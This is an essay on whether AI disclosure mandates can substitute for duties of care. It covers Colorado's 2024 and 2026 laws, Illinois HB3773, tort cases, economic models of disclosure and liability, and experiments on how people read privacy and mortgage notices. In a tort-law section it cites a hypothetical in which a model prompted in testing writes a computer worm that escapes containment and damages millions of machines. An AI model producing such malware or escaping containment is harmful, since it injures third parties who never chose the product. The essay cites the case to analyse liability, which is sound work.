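# Can transparency mandates substitute for duties of care in AI regulation?

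## What disclosure rules and duties of care each require

Laws on artificial intelligence protect people in two main ways. Some require companies to disclose information about their systems, and others require them to act with care or to find and reduce the risks their systems create. A *disclosure mandate*, or transparency mandate, legally requires someone to give information to consumers, the public, business customers or a regulator. A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others, whatever one has disclosed. Many statutes contain some of each, and legislatures sometimes replace one with the other. In May 2026, Colorado replaced a duty of care with lighter disclosure requirements, weeks before the duty was due to take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

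Whether such a trade leaves people less safe depends on how much harm disclosure can prevent on its own. Disclosure is a *substitute* for a duty if it reduces harm about as much as the duty would. It is a *complement* if it makes a duty work better, for instance by giving an injured person the evidence she needs to sue, and a rule can do this well even if it is a poor substitute.

### One hiring tool under two rules

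Suppose a logistics company buys software that ranks applicants for supervisor jobs. The software was trained on the company's past hires and gives low scores to people with gaps in their work history, so women who left work to raise children rank lower. The firm that made the software is the *developer*, and the logistics company, which uses it on other people, is the *deployer*. Hiring is a *consequential decision*, a term that covers decisions about a person's access to work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public services.

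Under a disclosure rule, the company must tell applicants about the software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, requires the company to give notice before using the software that it plays a part in the decision. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If the company turns someone down, it has thirty days to send her a plain-language account of the decision and the software's role in it. She may correct wrong data about herself and ask for a trained person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That last right goes beyond disclosure, since a human reviewer could reverse her rejection. But the company can do all of this without checking how the software scores women against men, and the software can still penalize the next applicant for career gaps.

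Under a duty of care, the company must test the tool for bias and fix what it finds, and is held responsible if it doesn't. The Colorado General Assembly's earlier law, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required deployers to use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The main required steps were a risk-management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review. HR Dive, a trade news site, noted that employers would also have had to repeat the assessment within 90 days of modifying a system. A company that took those steps seriously would have compared scores across groups, found the career-gap penalty, and removed it or dropped the software. The applicant would have benefited even if she never learned that software had ranked her.

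Illinois has put both kinds of rule into one statute. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *IL HB3773* (2024), an employer violates civil rights law if it fails to give notice of its AI use, and separately if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. Both parts took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* (2024). The second part is actually stricter than a duty of care, because liability depends on the tool's effect and not on how careful the employer was.

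### What makes a duty substantive

A duty is substantive when it governs conduct, so a company cannot meet it just by disclosing information. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a Texas Supreme Court product liability case, an exploding tyre had injured a man who could have avoided the accident by following the product's warnings. The court had to decide whether a manufacturer that knew of a safer design was still liable, and it held that an adequate warning does not by itself prove that a product is free of defects. The claim was in strict liability, where the injured person need not prove carelessness, but the reasoning is relevant to duties of care too. As Ausness explains in *When Warnings Alone Won't Do*, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats an adequate warning as one factor among several in judging a design. By the same logic,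 a notice on the logistics company's careers page would count in the company's favour but would not be enough to show that it had met its duty of care.

A company can also breach its duty of care while following common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. The court weighed the cost of a receiver against the value of the cargo lost without it, a comparison that economists later built into a formal model of care. In the EU, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission abandoned in 2025, would have defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law" to avoid damage to life, physical integrity, property and fundamental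 rights.

Some statutes treat disclosure as evidence of care. Colorado's 2024 act required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care, and it presumed that a developer had done so if it met certain requirements. The requirements listed in the Colorado General Assembly's official summary are all disclosures: documents for deployers, a public statement, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general and to customers. The attorney general could have rebutted the presumption, but a developer could still have largely established reasonable care through disclosure. A duty's name therefore doesn't reliably show how much it requires.

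### Duties enforced before harm and after it

*Negligence* is the part of tort law that makes people who fail to take reasonable care pay for the harm that results. Victims enforce it by suing after the harm has occurred. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress that, by default, everyone owes reasonable care to all those whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers at an AI company prompt a model to write a computer worm in a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines suffer *third-party harm*, meaning harm to people who neither bought nor chose the product. No disclosure could have helped them avoid it, but they may have a claim in negligence.

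However, the general duty of care mainly covers injury to people and property. Being turned down for a job is neither, so a rejected applicant would look to discrimination law before negligence. An injured person must also show that the company's conduct caused the harm, and she may never find out that an AI system was involved.

A *risk-management duty* is a statutory duty to assess, reduce and monitor risks. It specifies in advance part of what care requires, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt. No victim has to notice an injury, find a lawyer or prove causation. In the hiring case, a missing impact assessment would be a breach on the first day of recruitment. But someone has to know beforehand which steps are worth requiring, and a company can complete those steps without attending to the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the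 2011 Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

Negligence is more flexible, since a court judges each case on its facts and with hindsight. It is also slow, and most claims settle before a judge has clarified the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one, but they see the two as mutually reinforcing. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, and they usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for a defence, so a company that has complied with the statute still has a reason to fix a hazard it knows about.

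### The four audiences for disclosure

Scholars who disagree about disclosure are often describing different audiences. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) discuss standard information that one party must give another who faces an unfamiliar choice, such as loan terms for a borrower, surgical risks for a patient or a Miranda warning for a suspect. They conclude that this kind of disclosure chronically fails. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) study facts that organisations must publish to everyone, in comparable form and at regular intervals, such as factories' toxic releases. They find that this kind sometimes works, under demanding conditions. Charles Howland made much the same point in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a set of responses to a later book by Ben-Shahar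 and Schneider. He argued that many of their criticisms fall short for environmental, health and safety disclosures other than product warnings.

Disclosure can reduce harm to *consumers*, a term that in these statutes includes job applicants, by letting them avoid risks they know about and take their business elsewhere. This requires alternatives. An applicant who withdraws because she dislikes the ranking software gives up her chance at the job, while the company loses almost nothing. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances in workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other places to work and little power to change conditions where they were.

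*Business customers* choose too, with more expertise and bargaining power. Under Colorado's 2026 law, a developer must describe the tool's intended uses, its known limits and risks, and the categories of data used to train it. The logistics company could use that description to switch suppliers or turn off the scoring of career gaps. But the description may not reveal the bias. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that representative training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. The employer also chooses a tool whose harm falls on applicants, so it has a strong reason to look for bias only if it will be held responsible for it.

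The public rarely reads technical documents. It depends on journalists, researchers, auditors, investors and watchdogs, known as *information intermediaries*, to read disclosures and act on them or pass them on. These intermediaries put pressure on companies. In the United States, for example, environmental groups turned pollution reports into factory rankings that residents could search by postal code. A newspaper might do something similar with employers' statements about hiring software if the statements contained comparable figures.

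Regulators can use what companies tell them for enforcement, including information the companies could not safely publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that sharing sensitive commercial information with the government carries little risk if the government keeps it secure. But if a regulator learns that a tool is biased and no rule prohibits biased tools, it can punish only false or missing statements. Disclosure to regulators is therefore almost always a complement to some other duty.

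Disclosure can also lead companies to correct themselves, and this does not depend on any one audience. A company that has to measure something may change its behavior because it dislikes what it finds or expects trouble once the figures come out. Fung and colleagues report that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases were made public.

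### Why lawmakers like disclosure

According to The American Prospect, Fung, Graham and Weil counted 133 targeted disclosure policies that the US federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005. In *Targeting Transparency*, they observe that governments turn to such policies when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

Disclosure is appealing partly because its visible cost is low. To implement its 2026 AI law, the Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the state's lawyers would need 0.4 of an extra employee. Disclosure also spares legislators from setting standards, so nobody in Colorado had to decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores is too large. And it leaves prices and quality alone and lets people decide for themselves. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that the US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model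 for much of the disclosure law that followed, by 92 votes to none. They add that the affected companies rarely resist hard, because they prefer disclosure to harsher rules.

In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Lauren Willis accepts that disclosure often fails but blames a deeper failure to regulate markets, which lets firms use disclosure to take advantage of consumers. In her view, a notice can do harm if it shifts responsibility to the person who receives it. Colorado's 2026 law guards against the crudest form of this shift, because a company that has given every required notice can still face a discrimination claim and cannot use its compliance as a defence.

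### Five tests for a substitute

Five questions decide whether a disclosure rule can do the work of a duty of care:

1. Do people receive the information and understand it?
2. Does anyone act on it?
3. Does the discloser change what it does?
4. Does harm fall?
5. Does harm fall as much as it would under a duty?

The questions follow what Fung and colleagues call the action cycle. A rule produces new information, users take it in and act, and the discloser notices their actions and responds. The cycle can fail at any step. Even a completed cycle may not achieve the rule's purpose, so they distinguish rules that have effects from rules that are effective. If shoppers use nutrition labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour but done little to reduce heart disease. The logistics company might likewise respond to complaints only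 by rewriting its notice.

Disclosure can still work when it fails the second test, because a company may correct itself before anyone else reacts. Passing the first test depends on the company having published the right facts, and on those facts being true. Shen and colleagues describe a gap between what AI data rules aim at and what they make companies disclose, and another between the duty to disclose and its enforcement. Food labels, a common model for AI disclosure, have the same enforcement gap. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped verifying labels that way.

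The fifth test is the hardest to run because it needs evidence on the same kind of harm under both types of rule. It also has to compare disclosure with duties as courts and regulators actually enforce them, since an unenforced duty may reduce harm no more than an unread notice. AI laws have produced little evidence so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, it was too early to assess in detail how new requirements in the EU, South Korea and California would affect companies' practices or the resulting harm. Older rules on food, finance, medicine and pollution have a much longer record.

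## What economic theory predicts

Economists modelled transparency mandates and duties of care long before AI laws existed. They worked out when sellers will reveal what they know about a product, with or without a law, and when the threat of paying for harm makes a firm careful. Together, their models predict which harms each kind of rule will handle badly.

### Unraveling

Suppose four firms sell similar software that differs only in how safe it is for the user. If buyers could tell the products apart, they would pay $100 for the safest, $80 for the next, and then $60 and $40. They can't, so if every firm stays silent about safety, buyers pay the average, $70.

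The firm with the $100 product loses $30 by staying silent, so it publishes its safety record, and so does the $80 firm. Buyers now know that any silent firm has a $60 or a $40 product, and they offer $50. The $60 firm can get more by disclosing, so it does. Buyers correctly conclude that the one firm still silent has the worst product, and they pay $40 for it. They end up fully informed, although no law required disclosure.

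Economists call this process *unraveling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it works even for a monopolist that sells to each customer only once, which is when a seller has most to gain by misleading people. He imagines a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same logic, a box with no label must be empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot lie, and a buyer who treats every omission as a bad sign.

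Unraveling also gives firms a reason to make their products safer. If the $60 firm can bring its product up to the $80 standard for less than $20 a copy, it will do so even without a duty of care. Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, governments have no reason to require it, and a law against lying is enough. But he told readers to view this conclusion with "extreme caution", because it fails once disclosure is costly.

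### Where unraveling stops

Proving that software is safe is rarely free. Suppose testing it and proving the result costs $15 a copy. The $100 and $80 firms still disclose. The $60 firm would keep only $45 if it disclosed, which is less than the $50 that buyers offer a silent firm, so it stays silent alongside the $40 firm. The $40 firm now gains nothing by making its product as safe as the $60 firm's, because buyers would still offer it $50. A disclosure mandate would restore its incentive to improve safety, though both firms would have to pay for the tests.

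Buyers must also be able to rely on what sellers tell them. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the result depends on antifraud law strong enough to keep sellers truthful. A court can punish a false claim only if someone can check it. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor. An AI developer's statement that it takes safety seriously is about as hard to check as the doctor's claim.

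Grossman's solution for claims that nobody can check is a warranty. A firm that cannot prove its product's quality can promise to pay if the product breaks down, and buyers will distrust any firm that offers less than full cover. A warranty is liability that a firm accepts by choice, though it protects only the buyer. So even the theory most favourable to disclosure relies on liability where quality is hard to verify.

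Milgrom shows that if a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A developer whose readers can follow only three test results out of twenty will publish its best three. Careful readers will infer that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three, but they won't know how much worse they are. A law that specifies which results to publish should therefore do more good than one that lets the developer choose. Milgrom's model also allows an outcome in which buyers ignore the seller and the seller tells them nothing useful. Milgrom dismisses this outcome as unreasonable because buyers would be ignoring precise information. Whether real people read as sceptically as the model assumes is a question for experiments.

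Buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence only if they know that the seller has the information. In Grossman's example, customers know that the seller has counted the apples. But if some software firms have never tested their products, buyers can't tell whether a silent firm got terrible results or never ran any tests. This problem is serious for a new technology, because outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run.

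Buyers may also disagree about what counts as good. A company that reveals how often its chatbot refuses medical questions will reassure some customers and annoy others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how a firm unsure what its audience wants may prefer to say nothing. *Strategic information disclosure* (2011) shows that unraveling can fail even when disclosure is free. If tastes differ in certain ways, better-informed customers become more sensitive to price, which forces competing firms to charge less, so even firms with good products may prefer to keep quiet.

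A well-designed mandate can deal with several of these failures by punishing lies, setting a common format and making firms run tests. Grossman himself saw a case for mandates where buyers would not know what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. But unraveling also requires the person who reads the information to be the one who would be hurt, and no disclosure rule can ensure that.

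### Customers and strangers

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, distinguishes a customer whose water heater bursts from a stranger whose car is damaged by a company's truck. Suppose a $10 safety valve cuts the expected flood damage from each heater from $50 to $10. A customer who can see each manufacturer's risk will add the expected damage to the price when she compares heaters. She will buy the one with the valve, because the valve and the remaining risk together cost her $20, compared with $50 in expected damage without it. The manufacturer therefore has reason enough to fit the valve even if no court would ever make it pay for the damage.

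If customers know only the average risk across all manufacturers, a manufacturer that fits the valve cannot charge more for it, so none fits it. Liability would solve this problem, and so would a rule requiring disclosure of each manufacturer's risk. In theory, then, disclosure can fully substitute for a duty of care when customers understand the danger and have alternatives.

The stranger pays the trucking company nothing, so she has no payment to withhold, and the company's customers have no selfish reason to pay extra for careful driving. Without liability or regulation, the company has no financial reason to protect her, however well informed everyone is. But the models leave out people who care about strangers, and journalists and investors who may act on strangers' behalf. Disclosure could still protect third parties through them, but unraveling is no reason to expect that it will.

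### What reasonable care costs

The formula that economists use for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. Under Judge Hand's formula, an owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). In January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, broke away from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted her lines. A tanker's propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody noticed the leak. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, because crews were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbor.

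Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare B with the expected harm that a precaution *prevents*. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, which is an expected harm of $5 million. A $2 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $1 million. Because the precaution costs less than the $4 million of expected harm it prevents, a firm that skips it is negligent.

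With perfect enforcement, liability makes the firm take the precaution. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm it causes, so it expects to spend $3 million in total if it takes the precaution and $5 million if it doesn't. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes no damages, so it expects to spend $2 million rather than $5 million.

Even when courts enforce negligence perfectly, a firm that takes the $2 million precaution doesn't pay for the $1 million of expected harm that remains, so it ignores that harm when it decides whether to release the system. If the release is worth $2.5 million to the firm, it will go ahead, although the precaution and the remaining harm together cost society $3 million. Shavell shows that negligence generally leads to too much of a risky activity, because courts judge how carefully a firm acted but seldom whether it should have acted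 at all.

### The same precaution under imperfect rules

Now suppose the firm has to publish the risk but nobody can sue it. Customers would bear a tenth of the harm, and a fifth of them would react by paying more for a safer system or leaving an unsafe one. The precaution prevents $4 million of expected harm, of which $400,000 would have fallen on customers, including $80,000 on those who react. The firm would therefore gain $80,000 from a precaution that costs $2 million, so it doesn't take it. If every customer reacted, the gain would still be only $400,000. Disclosure alone would lead the firm to take the precaution only if the customers who react bore more than half of the harm.

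Liability performs better, but it can fail too. The table shows what the firm gains by taking the $2 million precaution. In the first three rows, the firm can pay for the whole loss.

| Enforcement and assets | Gain under strict liability | Gain under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm always pays | $4m: takes the precaution | $5m: takes it |
| The firm pays in 60% of cases | $2.4m: takes it | $3m: takes it |
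| The firm pays in 40% of cases | $1.6m: skips it | $2m: breaks even |
| The firm always pays but has only $100m | $0.8m: skips it | $1m: skips it |

The gains are larger under negligence because a firm that takes due care avoids liability entirely, while under strict liability due care only reduces its chance of an accident.

In the same example, disclosure can also complement liability. Suppose published test results help victims prove their cases, and the share of cases in which the firm pays rises from 40% to 60%. Under strict liability, this makes the precaution worth $800,000 more to the firm, enough that the firm now takes it. That increase is ten times the $80,000 the firm stood to gain from its customers' reactions.

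All of this assumes that the firm estimates the risk correctly. A firm that believed the precaution would cut the chance of disaster from 0.4% to 0.08% would expect to gain only $1.6 million from it, even under strict liability with perfect enforcement, and would skip it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under liability alone, the firms most eager to release AI models may be those that most underestimate the danger. A regulator who requires the precaution doesn't have to rely on the firm's own estimate.

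### Losses too large to pay or too hard to trace

In the last row of the table, the firm cannot pay. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one, since either would take everything he has. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the AI example, the firm takes the precaution only if it has more than $250 million to lose under strict liability, or more than $200 million under negligence. Companies can also reduce what victims could collect, for example by borrowing against their assets so that lenders are paid first.

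Insurance could cover losses that the firm can't, but the firm has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, full cover would cost the $100 million firm $5 million, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. If the law makes insurance compulsory, the effect on the firm's behavior depends on whether the insurer can verify the precaution. An insurer that can verify it will lower the price to $1 million once the firm has taken it, so the firm spends $2 million to save $4 million. An insurer that can't verify it has to charge the same either way, and the fully insured firm then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may find catastrophic AI risks impossible to insure.

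Shavell's survey suggests other remedies, including minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties, and making a richer party liable for the injurer, as employers are for their employees. A tax equal to the expected harm would also work here. The firm could afford a $5 million tax, and it would take the precaution to reduce the tax to $1 million. But someone outside the firm must know the risk to set either the tax or the insurance premium. Giving test results to an insurer or a tax authority could therefore improve safety more than posting them on a website.

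Other firms could pay for the harm they cause but may escape liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who escape being caught from injurers who cannot pay, which earlier writers had treated as the same problem. The two problems need different remedies. If a firm owes $500 million in damages but pays in only 40% of cases, a court can restore its incentives by multiplying damages by 2.5, to $1.25 billion. The increase does not affect the incentives of a firm with $100 million, which could not have paid the original $500 million.

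Courts traditionally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, which is hard to provide when several companies might have caused it. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write a computer worm, and the model is equally likely to have come from any of four companies. Each company has a 25% chance of being responsible, so none of them pays damages, and liability gives a company that foresees this no reason to take care. Courts have sometimes divided the damages among the possible defendants by market share instead.

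Victims may also find that a lawsuit isn't worth the money. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer could spend $1 to cut the chance of a $100 harm from 100% to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so she doesn't sue, and the injurer doesn't spend the $1. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost would fall from $100 to $4. Because victims may not sue, liability is a weak protection against harms that cost each of many people a small amount. It is also weak against enormous harms, partly because judges sometimes limit liability that seems too large or too indefinite to be fair, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

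### Liability compared with regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) bases the choice between liability and safety regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. If a company understands its own risks better than officials do, liability has an advantage because it lets the company choose the cheapest way to reduce them. If the company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably never be sued, regulation does better. Shavell concludes that liability is suitable for ordinary accidents, while many hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation.

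Disclosure and liability could both be at their weakest against severe harm from an advanced AI model, because such harm could fall mostly on strangers, exceed the developer's assets and be hard to trace. The theory therefore supports a risk-management duty for such harm, provided that regulators know which precautions to require. The maker of a biased hiring tool, by contrast, could usually pay for the harm. The main obstacle to holding it liable is a lack of evidence, which disclosure can supply.

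Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that because regulators lack knowledge and injurers can escape liability, either liability or regulation may work better than the other, and using both is generally best. The model doesn't include disclosure mandates, but it suggests a role for them, since a developer's reports could give regulators some of the knowledge they lack.

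### How penalties can discourage reporting

Companies may not file those reports if doing so exposes them to punishment. Suppose a company discovers that a fault in its system has caused harm. If it reports the fault, it pays $10 million. If it hides the fault, it has a 20% chance of being caught, in which case it pays the $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. Reporting is cheaper on average only if that penalty exceeds $40 million. If legislators double the payment for the harm and change nothing else, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $80 million, so a tougher duty can lead to fewer reports.

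Legislators could charge companies less if they report a fault, but this would also give them less reason to prevent it. Better detection avoids this trade-off. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, a concealment penalty of just over $10 million is enough to make reporting the better choice. But even then, the penalty won't work on a firm that cannot pay. A firm with $100 million that has caused a $500 million loss will lose everything if it reports the loss, but if it conceals the loss, it will lose everything only if someone finds out. No fine can change this because the firm has nothing more to lose, although the threat of prison might persuade its managers to report.

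Fear of liability can also stop a company from looking for problems. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that AI companies will avoid investigating or documenting risks because a written record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and keep records, treat such records as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for some risks, so that ignorance gives a company no advantage in court. A requirement to investigate is itself a risk-management duty, and disclosure may depend on it because companies can disclose only the risks they know about.

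A disclosure mandate can discourage testing even without liability for harm. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $100 or $40, and the law requires its maker to publish the results of any safety test. Without a test, the product sells for $70. With a test, it sells for $100 half the time and $40 the other half, which also averages $70, but the maker has to pay for the test. The maker therefore earns more on average by not testing, unless it expects to fix the problems a test finds.

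Penalties for leaving things out can make disclosures less useful. Grossman describes how a company that must disclose every important fact can expect buyers to sue after any bad event, claiming that it left something out. To protect itself, the company publishes an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant. Buyers then have to work harder to interpret the disclosures, and may no longer be able to tell from them which sellers are good.

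## Experiments on whether people understand and use disclosures

Unraveling depends on buyers noticing what a seller has left out, but experiments have mostly tested whether people take in what a seller does disclose, which is easier. Ben-Shahar (2017) argued in *The Failure of Transparency*, testimony to the US Congress, that people don't read disclosures, don't understand them when they do, and can't make good use of them even when the language is plain. Each failure needs a different remedy, because a clearer notice doesn't help someone who never opens it, and someone who understands a notice may still have no better option.

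### Whether people read

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A quick-join button let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% used it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which should take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms said that NameDrop would share members' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and that members would pay with their first-born child. About 98% of participants missed these clauses.

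Older people behaved similarly. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the study with 500 adults over 50, and 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The network was invented, which may have given participants little reason to be careful, but *Improving consumer comprehension* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019) cites a study of real shoppers in which only one or two in every thousand software buyers opened the license. Ben-Shahar calls this apathy rational, citing an estimate that reading every privacy notice a typical person receives in a year would take 76 days of full-time work.

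Lawmakers often respond by asking for simpler notices. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested that idea with an online survey about risky sexual behavior, run by a market research firm. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents believed the survey would help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice, or a blank screen. One version followed every best-practice guideline on titles, examples and layout, and another followed none. Even the clearest version said the researchers would sell people's answers, give them to insurers and not keep them secure.

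The format had little or no effect on what people understood, what rights they thought they had or how willing they were to share personal information. People were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen only a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure fails, so he and his coauthor circulated a draft of their paper to colleagues before collecting the data. That makes it harder to suspect them of choosing an analysis to fit their views.

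Their result is weaker evidence on whether plain language helps people who read it, because Ben-Shahar's own explanation is that people ignored the notice in every format. In *User-friendly yet rarely read*, which covers the redesign of a consent screen for a health insurer's chatbot, Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022) found that simpler wording helped users who read it to understand what would happen to their data, but that few users read it.

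A more promising remedy is to state the important fact in the choice itself. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, offered people online an extra 50 cents for their Facebook profile data. When the offer stated the trade outright, 67% refused. Far fewer refused when they had to click to find out whether they would be giving up their data, although clicking was free. Many people evidently cared about their privacy but preferred not to find out. A company can present only one or two facts this way, though, so somebody has to decide which matter most.

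### Whether readers understand

Plain writing helps people who are made to read. Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, had 300 people each judge 36 privacy policies for imaginary apps. For every app, the screen listed five features to avoid, such as use of the phone's location. In the rounds with money at stake, accepting an app with three or more of those features reduced a person's chance of winning $8. Participants had to scroll to the end of each policy before they could answer.

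People judged apps most accurately when the policy was short and covered only the five listed features. Adding ten irrelevant items hurt accuracy more than rewriting the policy in long-winded legal prose. Irrelevant detail led people to reject good apps, while wordiness led them to accept bad ones, which gives companies with bad terms a motive to write wordy policies. Raising the stakes reduced mistaken rejections much more than mistaken acceptances.

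Bucher and colleagues' results also expose a weakness in how some laws define clarity. New York and Florida require insurance policies to reach a minimum score on a formula based on word and sentence length. In the experiment, that formula detected wordiness but not irrelevant detail, which did more damage.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, studied forms that lenders were legally required to use. Working for the US Federal Trade Commission, they first interviewed 36 people who had taken out a mortgage in the previous four months. Most were happy with their loans at first, but many grew less happy as they went through their own paperwork. Some seemed to discover only then that the loan cost more than they had believed or carried a penalty for early repayment.

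The two economists then gave 819 recent borrowers, in 12 places across the country, the papers for two hypothetical loans. Half got the existing forms, and the other half got a three-page form that the researchers had designed from scratch, with the key costs on the first page. Borrowers answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the new one. The gap was larger for complicated loans (56% versus 78%) than for simple ones (66% versus 82%).

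| What borrowers had to identify | Failed with existing forms | Failed with new form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large balloon payment | 30% | 30% |

The new form helped most where it printed a total that borrowers had to work out for themselves from the old forms. It helped much less with the comparison loan shoppers most need to make, and almost a quarter of borrowers still couldn't tell which loan was cheaper. It made no difference to how many people failed to notice the balloon payment, a lump sum due at the end of the loan, which was $190,568 on the researchers' sample form.

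Lacko and Pappalardo's participants had less at stake than real borrowers, and so less reason to concentrate, but they read in a quiet room, without a closing deadline, a stack of other documents or a lender trying to hide the costs. A typical mortgage closing involves 49 separate disclosure documents, according to a count by Ben-Shahar and Schneider that Bubb (2015) repeats in *TMI?*, a review of their book. Even Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, admitted that he signed the documents for his own home loan without reading them.

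People can misunderstand a disclosure even when they read it carefully. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago Law School, Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 American email and social media users extracts from Google's and Facebook's privacy policies. Some saw older wording that courts or lawyers had considered too vague to count as consent, and others saw newer, explicit wording. Participants read closely, but many believed they had authorized practices they found highly intrusive, and which wording they saw made no measurable difference. Ordinary readers seem to assume that whatever a large company does must be allowed, rather than looking for permission in the text as lawyers do, and better drafting won't correct that assumption.

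When people misunderstand a disclosure because it is badly written, the best remedy may be a duty to make sure they understand it. Bucher and colleagues describe the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to test their communications before sending them to retail customers. If a firm tests its messages to increase sales, the regulator expects it to test equally well whether customers understand them. A firm can't meet this duty by handing over a document that nobody can follow.

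### Medical consent

Doctors who run clinical trials have to explain a study before anyone joins it, and researchers have been testing ways to do so since at least the 1960s. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier review in which only 50% of participants understood that chance would decide which treatment they got (randomization), and only 44% understood that they could withdraw.

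Flory and Emanuel reviewed trials of possible remedies in 2004. Videos, computer presentations and redesigned forms had only limited success. Having a member of the study team, or a neutral educator, spend more time talking with each participant seemed to work best.

Nishimura and colleagues updated that review with trials published up to September 2010, covering 54 interventions in 39 papers. Extra discussion significantly improved understanding in three of six trials, redesigned forms in nine of 22, and multimedia in five of 16. They also pooled the results where they could, measuring gains in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary) because the trials used different tests. Redesigned forms raised scores by 1.73 standard deviations, a very large effect, and multimedia by about 0.3, which could have been chance. For extra discussion, they report a gain of 0.53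 in the abstract and 1.03 in the results section, both statistically significant.

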